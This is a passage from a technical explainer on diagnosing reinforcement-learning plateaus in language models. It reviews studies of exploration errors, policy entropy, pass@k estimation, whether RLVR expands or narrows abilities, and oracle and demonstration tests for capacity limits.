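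Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, deal with this by asking what a perfect planner could earn from the information the agent has gathered. They call this planner an optimal exploitation oracle. If R* is the highest possible return, R_oracle is the planner's return and R is the agent's own, then

exploration gap = R* − R_oracle

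exploitation gap = R_oracle − R

The two gaps add up to the total shortfall. In one of their examples, the highest possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, which is also the most the planner could earn from what the agent knows, so the whole shortfall of 6 is an exploration gap. The agent then tries a new route and earns only 3, but with what the agent learns there, the planner could earn 12. The total shortfall doubles to 12 even though the exploration gap halves to 3.

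Grams and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 on mazes and grids of rooms containing balls worth different amounts. The models' weights did not change. Each model kept a history of its earlier episodes and had instructions to explore, and it could collect up to three balls per episode. These are some of the results from the last episode in the grids, as shares of the highest possible return:

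| Agent | Total shortfall | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Random walk | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini have similar totals for opposite reasons. Claude collected most of the value it had found but saw only 58% of the grid on average, less than the random walk's 69%. o1-mini saw 88% but collected far less than it could have from what it had found. This shortfall may not be a failure, because the instructions included exploration, and an agent can't explore and collect the best balls at the same time.

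The method needs a planner that is known to be optimal. In a small grid, a computer can find the best route. For most real tasks nobody has such a planner, and the results were unreliable when the team used a language model instead. The planner also doesn't share the agent's limits, so an agent that is too weak to use the information it has will appear to have an exploitation gap.

### Counting errors from actions

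Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, avoid the need for an optimal planner by counting only moves that no sensible strategy would include. Their agents walk through a grid, most of which they can't see at first, and look for tasks that they must complete in a certain order. At each step, what the agent already knows determines what it should do:

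- If no known task is ready, it must explore.
- If the final goal is ready, it must go there.
- If other tasks are ready and the whole map is known, it must go to one of them.
- If other tasks are ready and parts of the map are still unknown, it may do either.

Park and colleagues count a move as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. The move is an exploration error, an exploitation error or both, depending on what the agent should have been doing. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces between two useful destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. They therefore also keep a "stale score", which tracks repeated movement since the agent last made progress. The score rises when the agent closes a loop, uses the same path more than twice or visits the same cell more than twice, and each rise counts as an error. An agent can look down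 one corridor, return and try another without making an error, but returning to the junction for a third visit without having found anything is an error.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for almost all of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). The task's design explains part of this, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. In a task where everything is visible and the difficulty lies in planning, the result could easily be reversed.

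The team's experiment with memory is more useful for diagnosis. They gave two models a running summary of visited cells, reachable but unvisited cells and tasks that were ready. The summary contained only information the models had already seen. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%. Much of the models' apparent weakness at exploration was difficulty keeping track of where they had been. Their weights hadn't changed, so the original scores were not the limit of what they could do.

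The error rates may not be comparable between agents, even on the same map. Each rate is a share of the steps at which the agent should have been exploring or exploiting, and the agent's route determines how many such steps there are.

Poor exploration also appears in simpler tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than basic explore-then-exploit programs on every task and budget. When searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape, a 7-billion-parameter model often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby.

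All three studies measure how an agent explores within a task while its weights stay fixed. A team could run the same measures on copies of the model saved before and during a training plateau. If the exploration errors stay high throughout, the agent has not learned to explore.

### Entropy as a warning sign

For most RLVR runs, nobody has a map on which to count errors. The usual substitute is policy entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For one token it is

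H = −Σ p log p

and the training log shows the average over many tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, H is 0.06, and the model tries the second token only once in a hundred times.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it makes successful responses more probable. The model then tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and concentrates further on what it already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

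*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in 11 models. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. A simple formula fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy:

R = −a·e^H + b

R reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, that maximum is 0.5, and a model with an entropy of 0.1 already scores 0.479. On this account, a plateau at near-zero entropy is an exploration problem.

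The formula describes training in which nothing keeps entropy from falling, not learning in general. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, while accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then reached a plateau as its entropy collapsed. This is better evidence for an exploration problem than a correlation would be, because the team changed the entropy and the plateau moved.

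Entropy is much less useful for comparing runs. Jin and colleagues found that its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six RLVR algorithms on models of two sizes and found that the order by entropy didn't match the order by accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training and still scored 61% on a mathematics test with the smaller model and 71% with the larger one. Each algorithm was run only once on each model, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but this result suggests that low entropy doesn't always do serious harm.

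Yu and colleagues explain the mismatch by splitting entropy according to whether a response succeeds. If the model succeeds with probability p, the entropy of its complete responses is

H(all) = H(success or failure) + p·H(successes) + (1 − p)·H(failures)

Entropy may fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is the goal of training, or because it has stopped using some of its correct methods. In one study, failed responses had higher entropy per token than successful ones, so removing failures alone would lower the average. The trained models in that study also used a narrower range of correct methods than the original models. Either change can lower overall entropy, so a team that sees it fall should check whether the model's correct solutions to the same problem still differ from one another.

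### Varied answers that ignore the question

Steady entropy can be misleading too. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning remains varied but stops depending on the task, which the paper calls template collapse.

If X is the input and Z is the model's reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) measures how much responses to the same input vary, and entropy logs approximate it. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between input and reasoning, or how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

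Suppose eight puzzles each need a different plan. An agent that always uses the right plan has no variety within a puzzle, so its H(Z|X) is 0 and its I(X;Z) is 3 bits, enough to identify the puzzle. Another agent picks one of the eight plans at random whatever the puzzle, so its H(Z|X) is 3 bits and its I(X;Z) is 0. The second agent ignores the puzzle, but it looks like the better explorer in the entropy log.

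Wang and colleagues measure during training whether an agent's reasoning depends on its prompt. They compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then count how often the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, this retrieval accuracy would be about 1.6% for an agent that ignores its input. In their experiments, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles, navigation and mathematics, retrieval accuracy fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high.

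Their explanation starts with prompts on which all rollouts earn nearly the same reward. On these prompts, as in all-fail groups, the update comes mostly from the penalty for drifting from the reference model and any entropy bonus, which push the model in the same general direction regardless of the prompt. When the team trained only on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards, the agent solved 21% of its box-pushing puzzles, compared with 11% when it trained on the quarter with the least varied rewards. All-fail groups may therefore do some harm to training as well as wasting compute.

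Mutual information predicted performance better than entropy did, but not strongly. The best mutual-information measure had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. In one of the team's comparisons, keeping only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

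Retrieval accuracy is most useful when it falls towards chance during a plateau while entropy holds steady. More rollouts would then mostly repeat the same stock plans in different words, so a long run of failures would provide little evidence about whether the model could solve the task.

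## Sampling many attempts to look for rare successes

Training logs contain only a few rollouts per prompt at each step, so a problem the model solves 1% or 0.1% of the time can look like one it never solves. To check, a team can freeze the model, sample hundreds or thousands of attempts at each stalled problem and count the successes. Researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

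### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@50 is to make 50 attempts and record whether any of them succeeded. This gives only a yes or a no for each problem, and another 50 attempts might give the opposite answer. A better method is to make n attempts, with n larger than k, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include at least one success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, then C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures, so

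pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimator comes from 2021 work on models that write code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for mathematics and visual reasoning.

Suppose a model succeeds twice in 200 attempts. Its estimated pass@1 is 2/200, or 1%. The chance that a random selection of 50 of those attempts misses both successes is (150/200) × (149/199) ≈ 0.56, so the estimated pass@50 is about 44%.

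The estimator is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k) because any k of n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts. Substituting the measured 1% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler and gives 39.5% here, but estimates made this way are too low on average.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Two successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts pass@50 between 6% and 84%. Averages over hundreds of problems are much steadier, but anyone studying one stalled problem should look at the raw counts, c and n.

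Two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@256. A model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. A model that solves half of the problems in 2% of attempts and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is just under 50%.

### What zero successes show

If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. For 300 attempts, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%. In general, it is approximately 3/n.

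If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but it may still be above zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all 300 attempts about 74% of the time.

The table shows the bound for different numbers of attempts. The last column shows how often a GRPO group of eight rollouts would contain a success if the true rate equaled the bound.

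| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Groups of eight with a success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.29% |

If a model fails a problem in all 64 attempts, nearly a third of the training groups for that problem could still contain a success. Showing that successes would almost never occur in training takes far more attempts.

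The bound assumes independent attempts under fixed conditions, so it doesn't apply to other prompts, tools or sampling settings. It can also be wrong by chance: if a team tests 100 problems, each of which the model solves in 1% of attempts, about five will show no successes in 300 attempts. A small remaining success rate may matter even more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a user could make many more attempts than the evaluator did.

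### Does RLVR add abilities or make old ones reliable?

A dispute about what RLVR does centres on pass@k. Suppose a model initially solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, but after training solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45% because it solves A much more reliably, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because it has lost the ability to solve B.

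Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many real models. They compared RLVR-trained models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models (the same models before RLVR) on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

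They also followed one GRPO run on competition mathematics. The figures are percentages:

| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by 15 points in the first 150 steps but by only 3 in the next 300, which looks like the start of a plateau. Yet at step 450 the model could solve more than twice as many of those problems in 256 attempts as in one, so there were still many that it could solve only some of the time.

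A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Unlike RLVR, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They concluded that RLVR had made the models more reliable at what they could already do, without adding new abilities.

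*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR training can shrink a model's support, the set of correct responses with a probability above zero, but can't extend it. RLVR learns from responses that the model samples. If the model gives a correct response zero probability, it never samples that response, so no reward can reinforce it.

Taken literally, this claim has little bearing on language models, which give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Wu and colleagues therefore use a cut-off, counting a response as supported only if it is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. They argue that training can't raise a response's probability above the cut-off if it starts below. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their proof allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size,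 T the length of the response and K the number of updates. With η = 0.00001, T = 1,000 and K = 1,000, that factor is about 500 million. The proof treats any such growth as negligible because it lets the starting probability shrink towards zero, but a real starting probability is a fixed number. Training on one problem can also make a response to another more likely, since the same weights produce both.

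Their measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. Wu and colleagues gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem and counted which problems the base and trained versions solved at least once:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
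| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Luck explains some of the gains and some of the losses. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that the first solves it and the second doesn't, and the same chance of the reverse. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and for ProRL the losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one.

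### The case for new abilities

ProRL is an awkward example for the sceptics because its developers presented it as evidence that RLVR can add abilities. *ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier studies stopped training too soon and tested mainly on mathematics, where base models were already well trained. The team trained for much longer, on a wider mix of tasks, and took measures to keep entropy from collapsing. Four of the paper's authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

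Wu and colleagues did find clear gains for ProRL on some puzzles, including a harder version of graph colouring, but fewer than the original team had reported. This was partly because they marked the base model's answers differently. The base model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a palindrome, while ProRL had learned the expected format in training. With more forgiving marking and clearer prompts, the base model turned out to have some of the abilities that had seemed new in ProRL.

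Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides may be right about different stages of training. They work out how much an average update changes a token's logit, the number that the model turns into the token's probability. If π(v) is the probability of token v and A(v) is its advantage, the change is proportional to

π(v) × (A(v) − the average advantage over all tokens)

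A rare token therefore gains very little from each update, even if it is the best choice.

Suppose a model must choose one of three first steps. Step A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, B 10% and C 90%, and the model currently picks them with probabilities of 40%, 59.9% and 0.1%. If each step's reward is its success rate, the average reward is 0.30. The update to A is proportional to 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.12, and the update to C is proportional to 0.001 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.0006, which is 200 times smaller. At this stage the model mostly learns to prefer A to B.

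Once the model almost never chooses B, the average reward is about 0.60. A is very slightly worse than average, so its logit starts to fall and C's starts to rise. If the run stopped before this point, the model would appear to have settled on A, even though it could discover C in a much longer run.

But these are average updates. Hardly any real groups would contain C, and it may become even rarer before it starts to recover. The explanation also holds only if C is better than A. If both always led to a correct answer, a reward of 0 or 1 would do nothing to bring C back.

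Some training recipes do raise pass@k. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports that the RLVR stage of OLMo-3 7B raised average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks from 78.4% to 82.8%. Applying RLVR directly to a base model of about the same size raised it only from 75.4% to 76.0%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on progressively harder problems can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

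At the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues stated their conclusion more narrowly, applying it only to current RLVR in the open-source community. They suggested that more varied data, better exploration or interaction with tools might get past the limit.

### Agents need depth as well as attempts

An agent that uses tools can fail because it is allowed too few steps, and extra attempts can't fix that. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to search for the film to learn the director's name. If it is allowed only one search, it can't then search for the director.

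In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can include up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it with the pass@k formula, using a separate batch of attempts for each T.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small set of paragraphs. They then tested it on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem and up to five searches per attempt:

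| Type of problem | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last type, the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained model had learned to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve "at any sampling budget".

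The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. After 64 failures, the base model could still be solving a problem up to 4.6% of the time. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, and the mathematics problems show three gains and three losses. The team also trained a copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and comparing it with the GRPO model gives firmer evidence. On the dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine problems that the copy didn't, and the copy solved only one that the GRPO model didn't.

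Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is also close to the sceptics' view. They concluded that GRPO mostly made the agent favour search strategies it already had and make better use of what it found. Neither model benefited from more than about two searches.

A step limit T that is too low can produce zero successes on an agent task even if the model could solve it with more steps. A team that finds no successes should raise T before sampling more attempts.

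### Problems that training loses

Researchers call it pass@k inversion when a trained model does worse than its base model at large k. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) looks for the problems responsible. Zhou sorts 3,000 prompts by how often the base model solves them and focuses mostly on "boundary" prompts, where a single attempt succeeds less than 10% of the time but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds more than 40% of the time. These prompts have a per-attempt success rate between about 0.2% and 10%.

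The proposed cause is that most groups of attempts at these prompts contain no correct answer, while updates from easier prompts keep changing the same weights. The model can then lose the rare correct approach before training reinforces it.

In three runs, ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved. Zhou then changed how training handles prompts on which eight attempts by the base model all fail. For these prompts, training skips the usual GRPO update and instead penalises the model for drifting from the base. This reduced the average number of lost prompts to 91. On a separate test, pass@256 was 73.0% with this change, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

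These numbers need independent confirmation. The paper also reports an average of 201 lost prompts across all types, which contradicts the 654 lost boundary prompts unless the two counts use different definitions. Zhou describes the results as new measurements, but the base model and the first GRPO run have exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 scores on both benchmarks as Yue and colleagues published. The mechanism is plausible and fits the arithmetic of all-fail groups, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

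Zhou and Li (a different Zhou) studied the same problem in Countdown, a game in which a player combines three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For instance, the player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers know which ones a model has missed.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and made 320 attempts at each of 150 test problems:

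| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

In 256 attempts, the final model solves far fewer problems than the model at step 50 but more than the original model, so whether this run gained or lost abilities depends on the starting point. Zhou and Li measure losses from step 50 because the original model rarely wrote its answers in a valid format, so its low score may reflect poor formatting more than poor arithmetic.

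They then tested whether the model could no longer complete the missing solutions or just no longer started them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a problem in a given way is the probability of starting that way times the probability of finishing correctly from there. To measure the second probability, they gave the model the opening and had it complete the solution.

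Twenty-eight openings had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in a solution in 320 attempts at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the step-275 model finished correctly 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The later model could still complete these solutions but had almost stopped trying them. The model had already used these openings successfully, so the result doesn't show that it could complete every missing solution if given the opening.

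### When the count misleads

A high pass@k can come from lucky final answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains only a few of the successes, but it could matter in a close comparison. Code that must pass many tests is much harder to guess.

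A small verifier error causes the same problem. If a verifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of incorrect answers, pass@1 barely changes, but 256 attempts produce at least one false success on 72% of the problems the model can't solve. A team should read the successful attempts before relying on them, which is usually quick because there are few.

The sampling settings also affect whether rare successes appear. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. If a crucial token has a probability of 1% and its only rival has 99%, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 cuts that 1% to about 0.05%. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.95, the 1% token is removed, so no number of attempts will produce it. Yue and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p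 of 0.95 but trained at a temperature of 1.0, so training rollouts could include responses that were very unlikely in the evaluation.

Raising the temperature has limits too. Above 1.0, the base models in that study became less coherent and their scores fell. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In Countdown, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.7% but lowered pass@1 from 27.8% to 26.4%. To find out which successes could have come up during training, a team should first sample with the training settings. It can then try other settings to find out what the model can do.

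Contamination is another possible cause of high scores. If a problem and its answer appeared in the model's pretraining data, the model may remember the answer without being able to work it out. New problems avoid this, and a program can generate them for games such as Countdown. In their second experiment, Zhou and Li used a model that someone else had trained and removed any test problem that matched one of 50,000 published training examples, leaving 135 problems.

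Which model scores higher can also depend on k. Two models may score the same at 64 attempts and very differently at 1,024, so a comparison should show the whole curve, though even that covers only the values of k tested. As Yue and colleagues point out, random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so "solvable in the limit" isn't a useful definition of ability.

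Time and money limit how many attempts a team can sample. Zhai and colleagues needed 96,000 attempts per model to cover 300 short problems at five values of T. If an agent task takes two hours and costs $20 per attempt, 300 attempts at one task take 600 hours to run and cost $6,000. Even if all 300 failed, the true success rate could still be 1%. For long tasks, a team may be able to afford only eight or ten attempts, and finding no successes in so few is very weak evidence that the model can't solve the task.

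### What pass@k says about capacity

A high pass@k on the stalled problems argues against a capacity limit, because the same weights that usually fail have produced correct solutions. The success rate helps locate the problem. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so a plateau suggests that the model isn't learning from its successes. If it succeeds 0.05% of the time, only about one group in 250 contains a success, and the plateau looks much more like an exploration problem.

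The argument is weaker when success is easy to reach by luck. For example, if the linear XOR agent acts at random, it has a 99.6% chance of getting any one of the four situations right at least once in eight tries, but no setting of its weights gets all four right. Similarly, a model may sometimes solve each of two problems but be unable to solve both reliably.

Earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model) can provide the same kind of evidence. In the Countdown experiment, the model solved 33 problems at step 50 that it could not solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. The network was the same size at both steps, so it was large enough to solve each of those problems, though perhaps not while also retaining what it learned later.

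If 300 attempts all fail, the cause could be either exploration or capacity. The 20-press lock is an exploration problem, and 300 random attempts have only a 0.03% chance of opening it. A linear XOR agent that has settled on its best policy has a capacity problem, and it always fails in the fourth situation. A million more attempts would probably open the lock, but a 40-press lock would need about a trillion. Telling the two causes apart usually requires a different test, which is to train the model on a correct solution and check whether it can learn it.

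## Testing whether the model can learn the solution

If a model can solve similar problems by itself after training on correct solutions, its plateau does not come from a lack of capacity. If it can't, the result is harder to read, because "capacity" can mean four different things:

- Representation: does any setting of the network's weights produce the right behaviour? For the linear XOR agent, none does.
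- Computation: can the network finish the necessary steps with the layers and tokens it has? A model that needs a page of working may fail when it has to answer at once.
- Knowledge: does the model have the facts and skills that the solution relies on?
- Plasticity: can the weights still adapt after long training?

A larger network helps most directly with representation. The other three may need room for more working, more pretraining or fresh weights.

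### Replacing parts of the learner with perfect ones

An oracle test replaces one part of the learner with a perfect version, and the improvement shows how much that part was limiting performance. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar et al., 2019) applies it to Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes DQN. These algorithms learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

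Q-learning relies on bootstrapping, which means using the learner's own estimates for later states as training targets. In each round the learner computes

target(s, a) = reward + γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)

where γ is a discount slightly below 1, and then trains the network to match the targets. This procedure is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Fu and colleagues used three versions of it:

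| Version | What the learner works from | Remaining sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-FQI | Every state and action, with targets computed from the environment's true rules | The network's limits and bootstrapping |
| Sampled-FQI | A sample of states and actions, with sampled outcomes | The same, plus sampling error and overfitting |
| Replay-FQI | Samples from a store of past experience | The same as Sampled-FQI, in a form close to DQN |

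Exact-FQI has nothing to explore, because it covers every situation in every round. If it still falls short, more experience would not help.

To measure the errors, the team needed the true Q-function, which a computer can find only in small environments. They used eight, including grid mazes, a cliff walk, simplified versions of two classic control tasks (a pendulum and a car on a hill) and a random graph. For each network size they compared two errors. The projection error is how far the network is from the true Q-function after training on it directly. The FQI error is how far the network is from the true Q-function after learning by Exact-FQI. If the projection error were 0.1 and the FQI error 0.4, the network's limits would account for 0.1 and bootstrapping for the other 0.3.

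Small networks had larger errors of both kinds. The gap between the two errors was often large, which means these networks could have represented better solutions than the ones they learned. Both problems were much smaller in large networks. The estimates diverged, growing far too large, in only 0.9% of the experiments with neural networks.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a bootstrapping network must represent every intermediate estimate as well as the solution. A standard two-state example shows how this can go wrong. An agent moves from state A to state B and stays there forever. It never receives a reward, so both states are worth 0. The model has one weight, w, and estimates the value of A as w and of B as 2w, so it can represent the right answer with w = 0. But both states lead to B, so both have the target 2γw, and the model can't give them equal values unless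 w is 0. A least-squares fit sets the new weight to 1.2γw. With γ = 0.95, w grows by 14% per round and is nearly 14 times as large after 20 rounds. With a separate entry for each state, the estimate for B would shrink by 5% per round, and both estimates would approach zero.

A larger network can therefore end a DQN plateau even if the smaller one could have represented the solution. This does not apply to GRPO, which does not bootstrap.

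The team then reintroduced sampling error. More samples led to faster learning and better final results. Large networks still did best despite overfitting, because the errors of small networks hurt performance more than overfitting did. In another oracle test, the team had the learner stop training at the best moment in each round, which cannot be determined in practice. This raised returns only modestly, so better stopping rules would not have helped much in those environments.

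The projection error corresponds roughly to the capacity gap in the earlier breakdown of the shortfall, and the rest of Exact-FQI's error corresponds to the learning gap. The match is only approximate because an agent with inaccurate Q-values still acts correctly if the best action has the highest estimate.

### Training on correct solutions

For most tasks nobody can compute a true Q-function, but it is often possible to get some correct solutions. The demonstration test uses them as an oracle for exploration, since they give the learner what a perfect explorer would have found:

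1. Collect solutions to the stalled problems from people, a stronger model, a search program or the model's own rare successes, and check them.
2. Set aside some variants of the problems for testing. Changing the names in a word problem is a weak test, because the same memorised steps still work. Changing the structure is a better one.
3. Train a copy of the stalled model to reproduce the other solutions, until it succeeds or stops improving.
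4. Sample attempts at the held-out variants, with the same tools and token limit as in the original run and no solution in the prompt.
5. Train a second copy on unrelated problems in the same answer format. In the Countdown experiment, the original model rarely wrote a valid answer, so some of the improvement after training on solutions could come from learning the format.

| Problems used in training | Held-out variants | Likely explanation |
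|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | The model can learn the behaviour, so the plateau comes from exploration or from a failure to learn from its own successes |
| Solved | Not solved | The model memorised the solutions, because they were too few or too similar, because training missed the general method, or because the method is beyond the model |
| Not solved | Not solved | The model can't represent or compute the solution, or training failed to find the right weights |

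The agent facing the 20-press lock can learn from a single demonstration, so it passes the test, while the linear XOR agent fails. The agent whose first choice decides the outcome also passes, although its problem is credit assignment. A pass therefore rules out model capacity, but you still need the success counts from the last section to tell whether the cause is exploration or credit assignment.

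A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that suitable weights exist and that training can reach them from the current ones, while a failure shows only that one attempt at training didn't work. In the search-agent experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the copy that imitated expert solutions solved fewer of the dependent-search questions than the copy trained with GRPO, so imitation alone would have underestimated what the model could learn. Before concluding that capacity is the problem, a team should try other learning rates, more examples and solutions broken into smaller steps. It should also try training on a single solution. If a large language model can't reproduce even that, the team should check the training code first.

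Passing the test shows that the model can learn the behaviour when shown it, but not that it could have found the behaviour by exploring. The solutions can contain facts that the model lacked and could not have learned from any amount of practice on its own attempts.

### Strategies that a model can use but not discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found a clear case of a model failing to learn a task it was able to perform. The task uses a graph with several equally long branches from a central node. The model sees the list of connections and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. It has to answer without writing out any steps, so it must trace the branch within a single pass through its layers. With k branches, guessing a branch at random succeeds 1/k of the time.

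The researchers trained each model on puzzles of one length at a time, giving it only the final answers, so it could not learn short puzzles first and build up. These are the greatest lengths at which each model beat chance:

| Model | Greatest length |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion, fine-tuned | 5 |
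| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt but no training | 7 |

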